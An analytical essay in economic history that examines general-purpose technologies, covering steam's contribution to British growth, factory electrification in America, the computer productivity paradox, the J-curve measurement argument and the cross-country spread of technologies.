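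The comparison works only if members of the category behave alike in some important way. "Monopoly" is an informative category because firms with a monopoly tend to charge higher prices. Once the definition excludes effects on growth, knowing that a technology is general-purpose does not help predict when its benefits will arrive or how large they will be. The underinvestment argument is more likely to offer a common lesson, since it implies that makers and users of any such technology will have trouble coordinating. But even that argument applies, to some degree, to any product whose buyers must do their own research.

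Bekar and colleagues concede that the concept of a general-purpose technology may not be useful to economic historians, and defend it mainly as a way to build growth models in which technology is more than a single number. Mokyr notes in his review of their earlier book that they deny general-purpose technologies drove the Industrial Revolution. He adds that they link only steam to the period from 1760 to 1830, and treat it as a relatively minor factor.

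## Steam and electric power in the factory

Almost every list of general-purpose technologies includes steam and electricity. Economists have estimated how much steam added to British growth, and engineers' reports describe in detail how electric motors changed American factories.

### How much steam added to British growth

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to measure how much steam contributed to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1910. Ordinary growth accounting treats all capital as a single category, but Crafts separated steam engines and railways from the rest. For each, Crafts counted one contribution from workers having more steam power to use and another from steam power becoming cheaper.

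His figures for steam engines between 1870 and 1910 show how the method works. Horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year. Income from the engines was about 2.2% of national income, so the extra power added 3.9 × 0.022, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 at 1900 prices. With almost 9.7 million horsepower in use by 1910, this saved the economy £37.7 million a year, or 1.84% of its output. Spread over 40 years, the saving added about 0.05 points a year, bringing the total to 0.14 points a year.

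| Britain | Steam engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800 to 1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830 to 1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850 to 1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870 to 1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the classic Industrial Revolution. Even at its peak, it accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in British output per hour, which was around 2% a year in the 1860s.

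James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts put the delay between the patent and steam's largest effect at about 80 years in an earlier version of *Steam as a general purpose technology*, and at about a hundred in the published version (Crafts, 2004). Both figures refer to the period from 1850 to 1870, 81 to 101 years after the patent.

Railways produced that peak in steam's contribution. The contribution of steam engines in factories and mines was still rising after 1870, when the first power stations were opening. Crafts counts all railway capital as steam technology because early railways depended entirely on steam, but much of that capital was track and bridges.

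The high cost of steam power caused the long delay. In a Manchester textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, falling to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. Water power was cheaper for many purposes, so steam did not match it until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. Steam engines then made up about 1.5% of the country's capital.

Watt's engines ran at low pressure, and higher pressure saved a great deal of coal. For work that took an early Newcomen engine 30 pounds of coal, a Watt engine used 12.5, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. Cornish tin mines used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there. Textile mills could not run them profitably until the 1840s, when a better boiler became available. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used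 almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

Growth accounting leaves out any inventions that steam prompted in other industries. Crafts thinks this omission is small before 1850, because inventors had originally developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. It may be larger after that, since the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, ran more smoothly, burned less fuel, and may have encouraged larger factories. Including such effects would make steam's influence look even later. The method also cannot show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because people would have invested in something else.

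The estimated contribution of additional steam power to growth in British industrial output per worker rose from 0.11 percentage points a year between 1830 and 1870 to 0.20 between 1870 and 1910. Total growth in industrial output per worker nearly halved between the same two periods, so the slowdown must have had another cause. This counts against one popular version of the idea that general-purpose technologies take turns driving growth, in which British growth slowed after 1870 because steam had run its course and electricity had not yet taken over.

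### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) describes how the engine turned metal shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. More belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above.

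The line shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. By estimates made at the time, turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room, and sometimes in the whole factory.

At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. They probably began in 1883, a year after Edison started selling electric power. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms with current from a dam upriver. Electricity gave such mills access to distant water power, and it also suited small workshops. A lecturer in 1891, quoted in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, calculated that the daily wage of the man needed to tend a small steam engine would buy five horsepower of electricity.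 Large factories gained less because their steam engines were already fairly efficient and their machines stayed in the same rows.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. With this arrangement, called group drive, a factory could run one department at night without running the others. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%. But fuel was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

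With group drive, factories also needed fewer holes in their walls and floors, so fires spread less easily and insurers charged less. Buildings could take new shapes too. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Belts from a central shaft could hardly have reached those wings.

Unit drive, the final stage, put a separate motor on each machine. It usually cost more to install than group drive because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, while a group's motor only had to supply the average needs of its machines, which rarely all worked at full power together. Motors for unit drive often had five to seven times the total capacity of those for group drive. Unit drive saved power and maintenance, but driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, so the savings were a weak reason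 to switch.

The stronger reason for giving each machine its own electric motor was that managers could then put the machines wherever they liked. They could arrange machines in the order the work was done, so workers spent less time moving materials. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the building, and roofs could be lighter and have skylights. Machines ran at steadier speeds because there were no belts to slip. A growing company could extend its factory without stopping production to rehang the shafts.

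With electric drive, the US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories often produced 20 or 30% more after installing electric drive, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Typical gains were probably smaller, since satisfied owners were more likely to tell engineering societies about their results. But a gain of even 5% would have been worth more than the coal savings.

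The switch from water to steam had changed factories much less than electrification did. According to Devine, it required no comparable change in layout, and manufacturers chose steam because it was cheaper or because it worked in places and seasons without enough running water.

### The share of power and the growth of productivity

The shares of factory power in this table come from Devine's figures for American manufacturing, and the growth rates come from his index of output per hour.

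| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth in output per hour until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 1.4% a year |
| 1899 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.1% |
| 1919 | 53% | 5.6% |
| 1929 | 78% | 2.0% (to 1937) |
| 1939 | 86% | |

The electric share rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, when productivity growth was the slowest in the table. Over the next decade the share rose by 25 points and productivity grew about five times as fast. The amount of electric power in factories therefore cannot by itself explain when productivity growth sped up.

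Devine argues that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. Nobody collected figures on how factories drove their machines, so he relies on indirect evidence. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and a 1928 textbook described building motors into machine tools as only a trend. Power companies became the main suppliers of factory electricity during the 1910s, which gave many small manufacturers access to it for the first time.

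Two other figures fit his explanation. Between 1919 and 1929, power capacity per unit of capital rose by 36%, as we would expect if factories were installing many separate motors. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen by half over the previous forty years, rose by half, as it would if factories were making better use of their buildings and machines. The jump may look larger than it was because 1919, just after the war, was an unusual year. But productivity growth also averaged 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953, compared with 1.3% before.

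### Why the gains took forty years

Paul David used this history to make an argument about general-purpose technologies. His papers *Computer and Dynamo* and *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compare the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator, to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Electric motors supplied only 5% of factory power in 1899, seventeen years after Edison's first power stations, and took almost two more decades to reach half. The largest gains came later, once manufacturers had reorganised their factories around the motors.

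David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists the changes that a new general-purpose technology may require, including new buildings and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits of thought. These changes usually take decades. Productivity can suffer in the meantime, because firms spend money on failed ideas and their old equipment loses value. David also warns that the gains are not guaranteed.

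The use of electric motors in factories depended on several complementary innovations. Nikola Tesla invented an alternating-current motor in 1888. It was cheaper and simpler than earlier motors and gave off no sparks, but its speed was hard to vary. It became more useful as manufacturers bought specialised machines that each worked within a narrow range of speeds. Steam turbines made electricity from large power stations cheaper. Some companies also needed help using electricity, and in 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend them motors and do the engineering work free of charge.

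Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, emphasise that manufacturers learn to get more out of a plant over years of running it, and that much of this knowledge is useful only in a plant of the same design. Suppose an old mill makes 100 rolls of cloth a day, while a new electric one would make 80 at first and 130 after ten years. The owner may reasonably keep the old mill, even though someone starting from nothing would build the electric one. New designs therefore spread slowly, and even the firms that adopt them take time to learn to use them well.

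Atkeson and Kehoe built a quantitative model on these assumptions. It produced a slow spread of technology and a delay in growth similar to the one in American data, so learning could have caused a delay of about that length. The result is weaker evidence that learning did cause the delay, because they designed the model to study it and because expensive electricity or unsuitable machine tools would also have slowed adoption.

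Devine's history gives their account some support. Power companies found it easier to sell to firms building new factories than to firms with their own generators, because few owners would scrap working equipment early. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962. But owners may keep old equipment simply because they have already paid for it, whether or not they have special skill in running it.

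### Electricity and information technology compared

In *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), Jovanovic and Rousseau examined how closely the histories of electricity and information technology match. They dated the start of each era to the year when the technology reached 1% use in the median sector. Other possible starting points were Edison's power station of 1882 for electricity and the large machines of the early 1950s for computers.

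"General Purpose Technologies", a 2005 paper by Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, dates the start of the electricity era to 1894, based on electric motors' share of horsepower in 15 manufacturing industries. It dates the start of the information technology era to 1971, based on computers' and software's share of all capital in 62 sectors. The paper treats an era as over when adoption levels off. Electricity's era ended in about 1929, while the spread of computers had not yet slowed when the paper was written.

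The 1% rule sets a lower bar for electricity than for computers. Motors were only part of a factory's capital, so 1% of horsepower was a much smaller investment than 1% of all capital. The electric era would have begun later if it were measured by share of capital, as the computer era is. Jovanovic and Rousseau accept that 1% may not be the right threshold, but it has the advantage of not depending on which invention a historian finds most important.

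Electricity spread through industry faster and more evenly than computers did. All 15 industries studied adopted it heavily, and those that used it most in 1889 were mostly still the heaviest users in 1954. Information technology made up more than 5% of capital in some sectors by 1975, while others hardly used it until after 1985. Households took up the two technologies at about the same speed. Nearly 70% of American homes had electricity by 1929, 35 years after the electrical era began.

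Electricity and computers differed far more in how quickly their prices fell. Relative to other consumer prices, the price of electricity fell by a factor of about 10 over the twentieth century, while the price of computers fell by a factor of about 10,000 in the forty years after 1960. Before 1960, electricity had become cheaper at roughly the same pace as equipment in general. The comparison with computers exaggerates the difference because the price of a kilowatt-hour does not reflect improvements in motors, but the gap is far too large for those improvements to explain.

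Productivity growth followed a roughly similar course in the electric and computer eras. It was fast around 1870, slower in the 1890s as electricity arrived, and faster again after 1915. In the computer era, it was slow at first and began to recover in the late 1990s. But growth had started to fall more than a decade before 1971, the year Jovanovic and Rousseau use as the start of the computer era, so by their dating, information technology cannot have started the slowdown. They also describe productivity growth in the 1930s and 1940s as low, whereas Gordon and Field found some of the fastest growth of the century in those decades.

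Jovanovic and Rousseau tested other predictions from models of general-purpose technologies, with mixed results. Patents per person surged in both eras, and many new companies joined the stock market. A new technology should also reduce the value of old companies. Share prices fell sharply in 1973 and 1974, but there was no comparable fall in the early 1890s. Small companies' shares, which should have done especially well in both eras, rose no faster than at other times. Industries that used more electricity had slightly more new companies on the stock market, but with only 15 industries the difference could easily be due to chance.

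Despite these differences, they conclude that the two eras are "strikingly similar" and that electricity and information technology are examples of the same process. They tested so many features of the economy that the eras were bound to resemble each other in some, which makes similarities easier to find than failures.

### Whether electricity caused the surge of the 1920s

Better evidence would come from comparing factories that electrified with similar ones that did not. Such comparisons are rare because the original returns of the American manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses reports from North Carolina's labour department, which published details of individual factories between 1905 and 1926. With these records, researchers can follow a factory before and after it installed motors. However, ambitious or growing firms may have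 electrified first, and they might have become more productive even without electrification.

Devine's memorandum describes one explanation other than electricity for the productivity gains after the First World War. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that the gains came as large companies run by professional managers matured. These managers coordinated the flow of materials between mines, factories and shops. In the early 1920s, Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors may have helped inside the factories, but much of the saving came from control over mines, shipping and railways.

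The economist Richard Langlois argues that total factor productivity grew across many sectors in the 1920s. He attributes this growth more to America's willingness to let new businesses destroy old ones than to electricity or the car (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023).

The pattern across industries does not show which of these explanations is right. The acceleration in labour productivity came almost entirely from manufacturing, which fits a change inside factories better than a change in national institutions. But the acceleration appeared in all manufacturing industries, although some had electrified much further than others by 1919. If motors were the main cause, the industries that electrified the most in the 1920s should have gained the most.

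In models by Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, a new general-purpose technology first slows growth, while firms prepare to use it, and then speeds it up. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that Britain, Germany and France were electrifying at about the same time as the United States. If the electric motor itself caused the American surge in productivity, productivity should have accelerated in these countries too. But British output per hour grew more slowly between the wars than before 1914.

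Defenders of the theory can reply that American companies made better use of the same motors because they had better managers, bigger markets or more new factories. This is plausible and agrees with David's emphasis on complementary changes, but it makes electricity one cause among several. Defenders could also credit electricity with Britain's fast growth after 1950, but only by allowing an even longer delay.

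Even in America, the surge is easier to see in manufacturing than in the whole economy. David reports that economy-wide total factor productivity, adjusted for the quality of labour and capital, grew at close to 1.4% a year throughout 1890–1966.

### Two histories and a general rule

Devine's case history establishes how electric motors could raise productivity. Engineers and managers described the changes as they made them and gave plausible reasons for them. Their accounts also show that fuel savings were too small to be the main benefit of electricity. They cannot establish how much of the national growth in productivity came from motors, because they cover only the factories that engineers chose to write about and don't show what those factories would have achieved without electricity.

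Steam and electricity are not enough evidence for a general rule about delays. Both took decades to have their largest effects, but for different reasons. Steam power needed better engines and boilers, while electric motors worked well enough by the 1890s but needed cheaper electricity and new factories. The delay was 80 to 100 years for steam and about 40 for electricity, though both figures depend on the starting date. Counting steam from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would add more than half a century to its delay.

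The cases are also not a random sample, because economists study steam and electricity for their eventual importance and leave out technologies that started slowly and never became important. They also give less attention to the laser, which spread widely without forcing firms to rebuild. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, describe long delays as a common feature of technological revolutions and attribute them to the investments that each new technology needs. But they rely on Crafts's estimates for steam, so their agreement with him does not add an independent case.

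## Computers and the internet, and why the gains came late

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to the New York Times Book Review. Economists call the puzzle he described the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox.

American productivity growth fell while computers were spreading. In one sample of American businesses, about 40% invested in computers in 1977 and more than 80% did so by the 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. The share of workers likely to use one rose from a quarter in 1987 to a half. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts growth in American output per hour at 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 and 1.2% between 1979 and 1997. At those rates, the time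 it takes output per hour to double lengthened from about 21 years to 58.

Computers may have done little for growth because they made up a small share of the country's capital. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) reviews this explanation among other common ones, as an objection to the claim that computers were "everywhere" in an economic sense. If computers earn 1% of national income and the stock of them grows by 20% a year, growth accounting credits them with 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, which is easy to miss. Some gains may also have gone unrecorded because output in services is hard to measure.

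However, the small size of the computer industry does not explain why growth slowed. If there were too few computers in the 1970s to raise national growth much, there were probably also too few to lower it much.

### Making computers and using them

Productivity growth recovered in the second half of the 1990s, after nearly 25 years of slow gains. Economists used growth accounting to estimate how much of the recovery came from making computers and how much from using them.

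Computer makers raise national productivity when the same staff and factories produce more computing power. If they produce 2% of national output and their total factor productivity grows by 20% a year, they add 0.4 points to national productivity growth, even if their customers gain nothing. Other firms raise output per hour by giving each worker more computing power. If computer capital per hour grows by 20% a year and earns 5% of national income, this adds 1 point to annual growth in output per hour.

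Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, asked why productivity grew faster in the late 1990s than in the early 1990s, and credited roughly two-thirds of the increase to firms' use of information technology and to the production of computers and their chips. They described the contribution from using the technology as large and the one from making it as important. Their earlier work with the same method had found only a modest effect up to the early 1990s, so the different result came from new data.

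Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh also found in 2000 that both making and using the technology mattered, and *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* described this as an emerging consensus. Jorgenson argued in *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that falling prices were the key to the surge. As computing power became cheaper, firms bought much more of it.

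This method cannot show whether the computers were worth buying, because it assumes that every machine earns its cost. It counts a contribution from computers even if managers wasted their money. It can also understate the contribution of computers, because when a shop reorganises its deliveries around a new computer system, much of the gain appears as total factor productivity in retailing.

Comparing industries is a better test. Bekar and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Fulvio Castellacci, who found that productivity growth rose in industries closely involved in making or using information technology and slowed in those tied to older mass production. The evidence for electric motors in the 1920s lacks this pattern because productivity accelerated in all manufacturing industries. Industries that used computers heavily may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the evidence linking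 the technology to the surge is stronger for computers than for motors.

### A model in which output falls first

In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1994), Helpman and Trajtenberg offered a general explanation for delays like this one. They assumed that every general-purpose technology needs its own complementary innovations, and that those made for the previous technology are useless with the new one.

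The economy then goes through two phases. In the development phase, firms keep producing with the old technology because the new one has too few complementary innovations. Some workers leave production to develop these innovations, and output stagnates or falls. The harvest phase starts once enough of them are ready. Firms switch to the new technology, and output rises above its old level. When another general-purpose technology arrives, the cycle starts again.

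In a simplified version, 100 workers each make one unit a year. Ten of them spend ten years developing a new technology, so output falls to 90. The technology then makes every worker 30% more productive and the ten return to production, so output rises to 130 and stays there for twenty years. Growth averages 0.9% a year over the whole cycle, but anyone judging the technology by output after nine years would conclude that it had made the country poorer.

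The jump is sudden because everyone switches at once. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) instead modeled industries adopting the technology one after another, using the spread of the transistor as their example. In their model, the economy passes through a series of two-phase cycles before it reaches sustained growth.

The model also implies that if only educated workers can develop the complementary innovations, their pay should rise relative to other workers' pay during the development phase. The pay gap did widen in America as computers spread, but it would also have widened if computers had simply made educated workers more useful.

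The model fits the slowdown of the 1970s poorly. In the example, output falls by 10% only if a tenth of the workforce leaves production, and an industry as small as computing seems unlikely to have drawn away so many people.

Bekar and colleagues argue that the predicted slowdown comes from these early models, not from the theory of general-purpose technologies as a whole. The models assume that the economy uses only one such technology at a time, and that people recognise a new one as soon as it arrives and can predict its value over its whole life. Even the early models differ on whether the slowdown starts immediately or after a lag, and on whether it affects productivity or real wages.

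In some later models, whether a slowdown occurs depends on how attractive research on the technology is compared with research on its uses. Bekar and colleagues point out that railways, iron steamships and biotechnology brought no clear slowdown followed by a surge. A new technology may only offset the falling returns from adding more machines of the same kind, so growth stays level when it would otherwise have fallen.

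This defence means that the productivity paradox does not refute the theory, but also that slow growth between 1973 and 1995 is not evidence that computers were leading to a later boom.

### Investment that nobody counts

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that part of the dip in measured productivity is a measurement error. A company that installs computers also has to train staff, rewrite software and redesign its procedures. This work has lasting value, much like a machine, but the national accounts mostly do not record it as investment. Statisticians therefore leave it out of output while the company is doing it, and out of capital once the company is benefiting from it.

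Suppose a company's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the company's ordering and stock control around new computers. Their work is worth $2 million and later brings in an extra $200,000 a year. Assume for simplicity that the computers cost nothing and the new system never wears out.

| | Before | During the two years | Afterwards |
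|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced per year | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.2 million |
| Uncounted investment per year | none | $1.0 million | none |
| Measured total factor productivity | starting level | 10% lower | 2% higher |
| True total factor productivity | starting level | unchanged | unchanged |

The company's true efficiency never changes. Measured productivity falls at first because statisticians count the ten workers but not the system they are building. It later rises above its starting level because the statisticians count the extra goods without counting the system as one of the inputs that produced them. On a graph, this dip and rise look roughly like a J.

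For an economy with one type of computer investment, true productivity growth minus measured growth is

(*m* − 1) × *s* × (*g*ᵢ − *g*ₖ),

where *m* is the total value created by each dollar of recorded investment, *s* is that investment's share of output, *g*ᵢ is its growth rate and *g*ₖ is the growth rate of the capital stock. If *m* is 10, *s* is 2%, investment grows by 10% a year and capital by 5%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.9 points a year. If investment growth then falls to 2%, they overstate it by about 0.5 points. When investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however much investment goes uncounted.

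Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer *m* from share prices. If a dollar of computer equipment adds $10 to a company's market value, they treat the other $9 as hidden investment and the cost of adjusting to the equipment. They lacked suitable data on individual firms' computers, so they relied on a 2002 study that put the figure at about $12, with a standard error of $4. The inference from share prices is the weakest step in the calculation, because investors may also value a company highly when it faces little competition or when they are caught up in a bubble, and the method would count the resulting value as hidden investment.

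"The Productivity J-Curve" found that uncounted spending on intangibles, such as training and new business processes, distorted productivity statistics most when it accompanied investment in software. Research and development had almost no such effect, because investment in it had grown steadily for decades. For computer hardware, slower investment after the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis had already led the statistics to overstate productivity growth slightly by 2016.

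The J-curve does not explain Solow's original puzzle, because in these estimates the gap between true and measured productivity becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after his remark.

It does not explain the slowdown after 2004 either. Measured total factor productivity grew by 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 0.40% from 2005 to 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' revised estimates put its true level 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. This widening gap adds only about 0.3 points a year to growth after 2004, a quarter of the slowdown. The adjustment also raises growth before 2004. In the original 2018 estimates, it raised growth more in the earlier period than in the later one, which increased the slowdown from 1.23 points a year to 1.68.

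### What the internet added

Whether the internet is a separate general-purpose technology depends on the definition. Bekar and colleagues count it as a separate one that computers made possible. The internet began with a narrow use, and few people expected it to spread across the economy. Jovanovic and Rousseau treat computers and the internet as parts of a single era. They note that each computer became more useful as more people connected.

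There is a good case for counting the internet as a separate general-purpose technology, and also for treating it as part of computing. It connects people in ways that no number of separate computers could, but it cannot work without computers, and better chips improve both. Counting it separately adds an entry to the list of general-purpose technologies but does not change any productivity figure.

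The internet's effect on measured productivity is hard to isolate. Growth accounting treats servers and software as information technology capital whether or not they are online. The internet spread during the productivity surge of 1995 to 2004, but computer prices were also falling fast, so its contribution is an unknown part of the total for information technology. Productivity growth then slowed just as broadband, smartphones and social media were reaching most people in rich countries.

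The economist Martin Feldstein thought the growth figures left out much of the internet's benefit to people. He observed that the telecoms industry's share of national output had hardly changed despite its many new services, according to Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*.

The uncounted benefits would have to be very large to make up for the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American output at the end of 2017 would have been $3.46 trillion higher, or about $10,600 per person. To fill the gap, free services would have to provide that much more uncounted value per person each year than they did in 2004.

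Erik Brynjolfsson, Felix Eggers and Avinash Gannamaneni tried to value such services by asking people how much they would need to be paid to go without them. The median respondent wanted about $17,500 to give up all search engines for a year, more than enough to fill the gap, but the question was hypothetical. In an experiment where some participants had to give up Facebook for a month, the median user asked for $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, or roughly $500 a year.

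Neither figure can be added directly to national output. National accounts record goods such as water at the price people pay, not at the far larger sum they would demand to go without them. Using that larger sum only for digital services would overstate recent growth relative to earlier growth. Syverson concluded in 2017 that mismeasurement of digital goods was probably too small to explain the slowdown.

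### Why the surge ended

Productivity growth also slowed outside America. In a talk also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) reported that it fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021.

Robert Gordon thinks the gains from computers and the internet were largely one-off. By the mid-2000s, most offices had replaced typewriters and filing cabinets with networked computers, and most large shops had installed barcode scanners. A change like this raises the level of productivity permanently but raises its growth rate only while the change is under way. If computers make offices 10% more productive over ten years, they add about one percentage point a year to productivity growth in those offices during that decade and nothing afterwards.

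Others expected a second wave of gains. Jovanovic and Rousseau argued in 2002 that growth would be faster in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s, because computer prices were falling rapidly and computers were still spreading. If information technology followed the same course as electricity, the largest gains were still to come. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that poor productivity figures are compatible with optimism about new technology, because the figures describe the past and major technologies require long periods of restructuring.

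The evidence so far favours Gordon's account of the surge. American output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year since 2000. To average 3.4% a year from 2000 to 2050, as it did from 1948 to 1973, it would have to grow by almost 5% a year from now on. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, says the boom driven by information technology petered out disappointingly early, after perhaps ten years. He also notes that radical new technologies did not drive the great boom after the Second World War, which weakens the case for expecting each new general-purpose technology to bring its own surge.

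But growth slowed in many countries at around the same time, which is a problem for Gordon's explanation. These countries adopted computers at different speeds, so the one-off gains should have run out at different times. The financial crisis of 2008 probably also lowered growth in many of them, and comparing average growth before and after 2004 cannot separate the two causes.

The partial recovery in American productivity growth since 2019 has fallen well short of the surge, when business productivity grew by close to 3% a year. It is also weak evidence for the J-curve, which predicts that measured productivity growth will overstate true growth once investment slows. But investment has not slowed, as companies have been rushing to build data centres, many of them for AI. Whether computers eventually bring a second wave therefore depends partly on whether AI counts as a later stage of computing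 or as a new general-purpose technology.

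## How fast new technologies spread

Steam, electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, partly because people adopted them slowly. If new technologies now spread faster, the next one could raise productivity sooner. Some writers also treat faster spread as a sign that technological change is accelerating. *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (Wagener, 2025), a report for a technology industry association, claims that people have adopted each general-purpose technology faster than the one before, and generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) fastest of all.

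A technology can spread quickly in two senses. It can reach a country soon after its invention, or people can use it widely once it arrives. A country may get its first telephone early and still have few a century later. Economists call the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country the adoption lag.

### Arrival and use across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They inferred the lags from records of how much each country used a technology. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates the idea by plotting landline phone calls, relative to national output, in six countries ranging from the United States to Burkina Faso. The six curves look like copies of one curve, shifted right where telephones arrived later and down where people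 used them less.

Researchers can tell a late start from low use only because use grows quickly soon after a technology arrives and more slowly later. If use is low but rising fast, the country probably started late. If it is low and rising slowly, the country probably started early but never used the technology much. If use grew at the same percentage rate throughout, the two cases would look the same. The adoption lags are therefore estimated with a model rather than taken from historical records.

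Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, or 47 in a 2008 draft. This lag was about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Lags shortened throughout the two centuries studied, so the trend began long before computers.

Records that stop around 2000 may exaggerate the trend toward faster adoption. For a technology invented in 1975, they cannot show a lag of more than about 25 years, and the average leaves out countries that had not yet adopted it. This problem is much smaller for railways and cars, which had a century or more to spread.

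Shorter lags can make technology seem to accelerate even if invention does not. Suppose that inventors produce one major technology every ten years, and that each takes 4.3 years less than the last to reach a certain country. The country then receives a new technology every 5.7 years, so its people see technologies arrive 75% more often than inventors produce them.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how intensively they were used. Poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones do, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. In Comin and Mestieri's model, late arrival explains much of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and low use explains its further growth in the twentieth. Poverty also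 limits which technologies people can buy, so causation probably runs both ways.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier study by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to contradict them. It found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, which halves the gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. Both findings can be true, because poor countries may catch up in their use of each technology over time and still end up further behind on newer technologies than they did on older ones.

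### From first sale to half of households

The table below uses American records to compare how fast several technologies spread within one country. Time is measured from when the public could first buy the product or a commercial service.

| Technology | First commercial sale or service | In half of US households | Years between | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1877 | 1946 | 69 | 32 |
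| Electricity | 1882 | 1924 | 42 | 14 |
| Radio | 1920 | 1931 | 11 | 5 |
| Television | 1941 | 1953 | 12 | 3 to 4 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 2000 | 25 | about 15 |
| Internet | 1989 | 2001 | 12 | 7 |
| Smartphone | 1994 | 2012 | 18 | about 3 |

The telephone and television dates come from *Selected Communications Media*, a US Census Bureau table, and most of the others come from *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), a post on the history blog The Pietist Schoolman. The blog says computers reached half of homes in 1996, but Census surveys did not find this until 2000. Smartphone surveys mostly counted people instead of households. PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift* reports that US smartphone adoption rose from 10% to 40% in two and a half years.

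Technologies spread much faster after electricity, but there is no clear trend from radio onwards. The internet took as long as television, and computers and smartphones took longer than radio. Wagener's claim holds for the three general-purpose technologies in the table, since electricity took 42 years, computers 25 and the internet 12. But these are only three cases, and in American industry electric motors spread faster than computers.

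The last column does not depend on the choice of a starting date. Television and smartphones spread fastest by this measure, though they did so more than half a century apart. The telephone's figure of 32 years is probably too low, because the blog shows telephones passing 10% in 1914, while the Census table shows them at 35% by 1920.

Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, used a similar measure for 31 electrical household goods sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual market, and one that reached 5% in 1980 took half as long. This is better evidence of acceleration than a comparison of seven famous technologies. Van den Bulte linked the speed of adoption to economic conditions, demographic change and the type of product. By 1980 almost every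 home also had the electricity supply these goods needed.

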